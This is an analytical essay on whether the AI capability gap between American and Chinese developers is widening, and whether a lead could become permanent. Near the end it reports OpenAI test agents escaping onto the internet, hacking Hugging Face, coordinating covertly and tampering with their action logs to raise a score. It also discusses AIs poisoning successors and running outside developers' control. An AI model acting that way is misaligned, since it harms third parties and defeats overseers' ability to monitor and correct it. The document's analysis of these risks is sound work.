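Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points and fourth place on the company's index. Song (2026), *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* ("Kimi K3.1 Pro is 2.8 times cheaper per task than Opus 5.5"), reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 53. Four days after the announcement, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index. The models had not changed, but Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, GPT-6 Astra rose to 57 and K3.1 Pro fell to 46.

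Qi reports that by early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each, and K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47. The gap had grown by 15 points. The new tests account for 9 of those, and the other 6 came from a month of American releases during which Moonshot had no new flagship model in the ranking.

Version 5 added two tests, each worth 15% of the index. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 programming tasks from real projects, graded on whether the person in charge of the project would accept the AI's change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks. Opus 5.5 beat K3.1 Pro by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by at least 18 on FrontierCode. Together, these two tests account for more than 6 points of the 12-point gap between the models on the index.

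Artificial Analysis also made an existing physics test harder by dropping the 30 of its 70 questions that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and K3.1 Pro 45%. If both could solve all 30 dropped questions, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 69%. Removing questions that every model gets right therefore widens the gap from 15 points to 27 without any change in the models.

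Qi thinks the revision was reasonable because long programming tasks and hard scientific problems now matter more than general knowledge. If that is right, as it may well be, Kimi's weaknesses already existed in early October and the old tests didn't detect them. The drop on 27 October is therefore not evidence that the gap was growing, since a better test can reveal a gap that was already there.

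Earlier revisions of the index also changed scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on 9 June and 60 a week later, under a revised index. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July but 44 in October, according to Schock (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* ("Kimi K3.1 Pro closes in on Claude Opus 5.5"). For this reason, Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of these scores, records the date and index version with each. A line drawn through the points in the first table would partly reflect changes in what Artificial Analysis chose to test.

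### Tuning, timing and what counts as a follower

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 suggests how much this can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was roughly level with American models that were two months old. On a set that CAISI had fixed in advance, which included non-public tests, V4 was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On one of the private tests, in which an AI rewrites programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public sets of mathematics problems, both scored near the maximum and within three points of each other.

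DeepSeek may have reported only the tests V4 did well on, without training for them. Tuning also can't explain all of the Chinese models' good results. In July, Kimi K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work, with a rating of 1543 against 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The test was fully private, so Moonshot could not have trained on its tasks. Artificial Analysis now draws 60% of its index from tests with private questions or answers, which should make tuning less of a problem in future comparisons.

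The gap rises and falls with release dates. The best open-weight models were 16 points behind in mid-June, and the release of Kimi K3 a month later brought them within 3 points. The December comparison was between American models from November and a Chinese model from October. Its 18-point gap is about the same as June's, although the tests differ, so part of the widening since July may reflect the usual wait for the next Chinese model.

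Release dates also don't show how long each company had its model before releasing it. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February, which would make it about five months old when K3 came out. Chinese companies also test their models before release, but probably for less time.

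The size of the gap also depends on which models count as open. Artificial Analysis called K3.1 Pro the top open-weight model before Moonshot had released its weights. K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, but the best models that anyone could download that day had 32 points, which put them 26 behind. The larger gap would matter more to a follower that needs to run the model on its own chips.

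The comparison also depends on how long each model thinks. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest thinking setting, which costs about $10 a task, and 35 at its lowest, which costs about $1. But higher spending doesn't fully explain the American lead, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at $1.27 a task.

Percentages are the hardest of these figures to interpret. CAISI rates GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800, which is 37% lower. The scale has no natural zero, so CAISI could add 1,000 to every rating without changing what the ratings mean, and V4 would then be 20% lower. Either way, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task would be more than twelve times V4's. On scales like this, a gap of 2.7% or 6% can't be converted into months or compared with a percentage from a different scale.

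### Are the gaps largest in the skills that AI research uses?

Artificial Analysis published separate scores for most of the tests in its new index. For each of these tests, the table below compares the best model with the best open-weight model, counting K3.1 Pro as open-weight. The last column divides the leader's odds of success by the follower's, because this ratio is easier to compare across tests than a difference in percentages.

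| Test | Leader | Best open-weight model | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 68% | 37% | 3.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 63% | 34% | 3.3 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (physics) | 72% | 45% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 46% | 28% | 2.2 |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where AI agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model. So in October followers were closest in programming and computer work, which the leading companies have automated most, and furthest behind in science and specialist knowledge. A strong self-improvement loop should produce roughly the opposite pattern.

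This result isn't decisive, because none of these tests covers AI research itself and programming scores don't measure the judgement that research needs. Copying also works well in programming. In April, CAISI's private programming test gave an odds ratio of about 4.5 between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4, far larger than the ratio on FrontierCode.

Kimi K3 trailed by much more on hacking tests, which also require long chains of correct steps, than on the general index that month. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American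 models completed 28.5. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few models had done before. The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so these figures compare what the companies had built, not what customers could use.

### Have the leading American companies drawn apart?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all automate research and can all buy the same chips. If small differences in how well a company uses its AI compounded quickly, one of them should be pulling away from the others.

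The gaps between leading and following models have not widened so far. Artificial Analysis put Anthropic about 5 points ahead of its closest rival in June, 1 point ahead in July and October, and 3 points ahead in December. Google's best model was 8 points behind the leader in late October and 3 behind about a month later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index in April, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of one another. By September OpenAI and Anthropic were 2 points apart.

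These figures are consistent with know-how spreading quickly between neighbouring companies, and also with the three companies having similar self-improvement loops that started at about the same time. They are evidence against a loop so strong that it turns a lead of a month or two into a commanding one within a year.

### Is Anthropic speeding up?

METR has the most direct evidence on how fast a leading developer is advancing. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

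With models from every developer included, METR's estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Epoch AI's scores also suggest that part of Anthropic's fast progress was catching up with the leader. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was almost 4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. By the following September, Anthropic was about half as far behind the leader.

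The size of the speedup also depends on the index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He trusts Anthropic's more as a sign of self-improvement, because programming feeds back into AI research. Epoch AI's scores suggest a smaller speedup for the frontier as a whole. The best score rose by about 1.1 points a month from August 2025 to April 2026, and by about 1.4 a month from April to September.

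If the frontier now moves 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as before and Chinese models stay the same number of months behind, the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 would grow to 11 to 15 points. Some evidence suggests the lag in months has held roughly steady. CAISI estimated eight months in April, and a late-November headline in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of up to nine. A Chinese model needed about 158 points in September to be only 8 behind GPT-6 Astra. Whether one scored that high would be better evidence than any comparison across versions of a changing index.

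### What could have widened the gap

The gap on Epoch AI's scale grew in late 2025, before most of the automation. Claude was still leading under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026. An older Epoch AI analysis suggests a different cause. In its data, models trained to reason at length improve two to three times as fast as other models, after a one-off jump. Developers made several changes at about the same time, including using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Both of these favour companies with plenty of chips.

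Compute is therefore a good candidate to explain a gap that grows slowly, but a weaker one for a sudden change in autumn 2026, because Chinese companies had been short of chips for years. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. That finding is only about the leader. A follower could still be slowing down because training agents takes more chips each year.

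Curbs on distillation and limits on who can use the best models should slow followers without speeding up leaders. By October there was little sign of this. On the same tests, K3.1 Pro scored 11 points more than K3, which was 14 weeks older. But Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on text it collected before the defences tightened, so models trained from scratch since September would be a fairer test. The Trump administration's science adviser said Moonshot had made K3 by distilling Fable 5. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, one researcher answered that Fable had been public for only a few weeks, which was too short to collect the data, train a model and release it.

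*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) splits Chinese capability into two parts to judge how much such curbs could do. One part comes from domestic chips, people and data, and the other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, spying and the use of American models for research. A curb could affect two followers with the same score very differently, depending on how they reached that score.

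The remaining possible explanation is AI-assisted research. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the guess is right, automation has begun to widen capability gaps moderately. The American leaders gained 6 points on K3.1 Pro in November, which is consistent with this, but one month of releases is too little to distinguish an effect of automation from ordinary differences in release timing.

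### What public models leave out

The gaps in the tables are all between released models, but the leaders do their research with internal ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the internal models makes the faster trend much clearer. It also raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

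The true gap is therefore probably larger than the published one. Anthropic's Model 2 suggests that in August the two differed by only about a month of progress, but no published measurement shows how large the difference is now. Followers have unreleased models too, which narrows the true gap somewhat. A leader also gets more from the same model if it can afford to run far more copies, which no benchmark measures.

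### Which data would separate the explanations

A simple improvement would be to run old and new models on a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability on one continuous scale. If the gap on that scale was already wide in the summer, the October drop was mostly a correction.

To test the effect of compute, researchers need to know what each company spends on training and experiments, so they can compare models built with similar resources. If chip shortages explain the gap, an American company with as little compute as Moonshot should be about as far behind. If restrictions on distillation explain it, the developers that Anthropic accuses of heavy copying should slow down more than Chinese companies with large stores of their own data. That slowdown should follow each new restriction by roughly the time it takes to train a model.

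To test whether automated research has widened the gap, the most useful figures would be the date each model finished training, its score at that point, and how much of the development work AI did. A gap caused by automation should appear first in the leading companies' internal models and only later in public rankings. It should grow fastest on tasks taken from AI research. Between companies with similar compute, such as OpenAI and Google, it should be wider when their levels of automation differ more.

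METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence because it could help other developers move faster.

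## Could a widening lead become permanent, and what could stop it?

Better AI gives its owner lasting power over rivals only if the owner uses it to gain other advantages, such as wealth, weapons or control of scarce resources. The owner can then keep that power even if the technical lead fades. A lead can also widen for years without giving the leader the power to command anyone.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

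In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could out-produce all the others combined without attacking anybody. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

National economies have been doubling roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, one that is eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this pattern to change once AI and robots can do all the work people do. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth would speed up as its economy got larger. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

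He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader starts with twice the follower's output and initially grows at 10% a year, while the follower grows at 5%. The leader's output is 3 times the follower's after five years, 11 times after nine, and about 50 times shortly before year ten. Yet the follower is on the same path, always ten years behind. This model makes the leader's output infinite after ten years, so it can only describe growth before physical limits slow it.

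Trade makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the other three-quarters had the same AI and traded with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

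Cutting off everyone else would also hurt such a bloc, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. The threat of a break alone might also win the leader a favourable trade deal.

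Davidson finds it more convincing to object that AI could spread to other countries. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. AI could spread in a similar way because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, who would build robots in Germany that would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer.

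He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Its members would have to trust each other, because a little over half of them could later use the same strategy to outgrow the others.

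American policy in 2026 fell well short of that effort. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and still let Chinese companies rent better chips.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world could lose its lead when technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. For example, less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country produced 90% of world output when collecting the rest became possible, and claimed 90% of that energy, its rivals could copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

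The leader would have to stay ahead until it could build industry in space, which might take much longer than a software lead lasts. In the earlier calculations, a leader with the same compute as its rivals kept a tenfold software advantage for less than a year and a half. It would need to turn that advantage into factories and machines before the advantage ran out. Other countries might also resist if they saw that they would never get another chance.

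Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it uses a temporary monopoly on the best AI to acquire $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If a rival will catch up in nine months, the company's capital must double every month to overtake the rest of the world, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matches people, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He now finds the scenario more plausible, because AI at the end of a software intelligence explosion would be more capable than AI that only matches people, and might build faster. He still considers it unlikely, partly because the company's own government would have strong reasons to step in.

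### Does the best AI win a war?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether having the best AI would let a country dominate others. They picture AI advancing through numbered levels. A country with level 30 might overpower one with level 15, but it might have no decisive advantage over one with level 29. Even if a future AI could defeat today's armies, its opponents would have advanced AI too.

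Weapons also take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed slowly, so a leader in software might have excellent designs but few factories to make them. Against a nuclear power, the leader would also need a way to prevent retaliation.

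Cyberattacks are an exception because they don't need factories. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and cite cyberspace as the example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves warn that AI might locate missiles and submarines or disable the systems that command them. They present this as a danger of racing, but it also weakens the argument that nuclear deterrence would protect a state that has fallen behind.

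The argument about levels is strongest when progress is slow, because a lag of a few months is then only a level or two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could open a much larger gap, but they doubt that anyone would stay in control of the AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If restrictions on chips seldom stop a self-improving leader, as in RAND's simulations, its rivals may turn to force. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". No major power would try to build superintelligence if each expected its rivals to wreck the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

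Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves more study, but they doubt it could hold progress back permanently. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and in time a project might no longer need the huge data centres that make good targets. Better defences could make deterrence more dangerous in the meantime. If a leader's AI found and fixed the flaws in its own systems, sabotage and hacking might stop working, and rivals would have only missiles left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it mistakenly believed a secret project was there, and start a nuclear war.

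The threat works only if a rival notices the danger in time. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not how good its software is, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. In an earlier example, a leader with a four-month head start was a hundredfold ahead before the follower had automated anything, so a government that waited for proof would have very little time to act.

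Sabotage can also lengthen a lead. Davidson mentions cyberattacks on rivals as one way a leading company might protect its monopoly, and the company with the best AI may also be the best at hacking.

### Government control

A government can restrain its own companies without military threats. Export controls took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use in June 2026, and American officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it, according to Fortune (2026). Both measures limited who could use a finished model, which is different from stopping research on the next one.

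A government may also prefer to use a lead itself. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system for slowing AI research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite, which would then pull further ahead.

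### Agreements to pace automated research

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The number of signatures later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it understated the danger, and doubted that security measures would help against a self-improving superintelligence.

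Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give illustrative numbers for two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

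Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change two of the numbers. They lower the reward for racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring domination. They also lower the reward to 1 for each country if both race, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe. A country now gets 3 points whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. So these numbers alone don't give a country a reason to hold back. The case against racing depends on being able to change what the rival does, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that agreements and deterrence could do this.

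IFP's response to the letter proposes a limited form of pacing. Experts would set thresholds in advance that define which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers and building applications. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

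Each country would need to check that the other was complying. Devices in a data centre could record its power use to show roughly what kind of work it was doing, and inspectors could rerun a small sample of its computations. But this technology is immature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people are working on it. Intelligence agencies would also have to look for undeclared data centres.

IFP also wants to extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years, through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The United States would then have time to be more careful. But a longer lag combined with faster progress would produce a very large capability gap. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, an eight-month lag would give the leader about 22 times as much as the follower, and a two-year lag 10,000 times as much. China might see little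 reason to sign an agreement that left it so far behind, and more reason to consider sabotage. An agreement that limited everyone's rate of progress would keep the capability gap small even if China stayed eight months behind.

A lead also lasts less time when followers can automate their research. If the United States stopped advancing when it was eight months ahead, and China then advanced ten times as fast as it does today, China would catch up in about 24 days.

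### When the leader slows itself

OpenAI slowed its own work in the summer of 2026. In July, about 1,200 AI agents that it was running separately on cybersecurity tests got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

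The next month OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed this.

Pausing research and holding back a release can have opposite effects on a lead. Suppose a follower is four months behind and effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, so the leader has 4.6 times as much effective compute as the follower. If the leader stops research for a month and the follower carries on, the ratio falls to 3.2. If the leader instead delays a release by a month but keeps using the model itself, the ratio stays at 4.6, and the follower waits another month to use the model for its own research.

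OpenAI's rules also cover some internal use. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the company introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra before its own staff could use it more widely. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed such a test, OpenAI's researchers also lost much of the benefit, but they may have kept using it if it fell short only of the standard for release. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra out by November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement.

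Followers will face similar safety problems when they reach the same capabilities. The leader loses little of its lead by pausing to fix these problems if followers later do the same, but followers that don't pause will catch up. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic as saying that slowing AI development would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A company that believes this will be reluctant to stop for long on its own. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work it can't make safe enough, but Lehane acknowledges that AI companies largely set their own rules, and he wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory.

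### When nobody controls the leading AI

A company or country can use its lead only if it controls the AI. Amadori and colleagues describe two schools of thought that largely agree on how quickly AI will advance but disagree about control. Supporters of the dominance doctrine believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it. Supporters of the extinction doctrine believe that people will probably lose control of it, in which case whoever builds it first gains nothing and may die with everyone else.

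Automating research could make it harder for people to keep control of AI. People who do less of the work have fewer chances to notice a problem and may lose the skill to fix it. Chan and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong goals could also "poison" the development of its successors, for instance by passing those goals on. If progress doubles in speed, researchers have half as long to look for such problems in each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. AI could speed up safety research too, but researchers would have to be able to trust the results.

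In the Hugging Face incident, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. But they were trying to get a higher score on a test, and OpenAI found out. To hold a lead of its own, an AI would need to keep running on computers that its developer couldn't switch off, and get enough chips to go on improving. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might form lasting networks outside their developers' data centres.

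Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the risk of losing control of AI makes lasting domination by one country less likely. But that risk doesn't narrow the capability gap. If the leading country lost control of its AI, other countries would face an AI more capable than their own that no government controlled, and threats or agreements aimed at the leading country would no longer restrain the AI.
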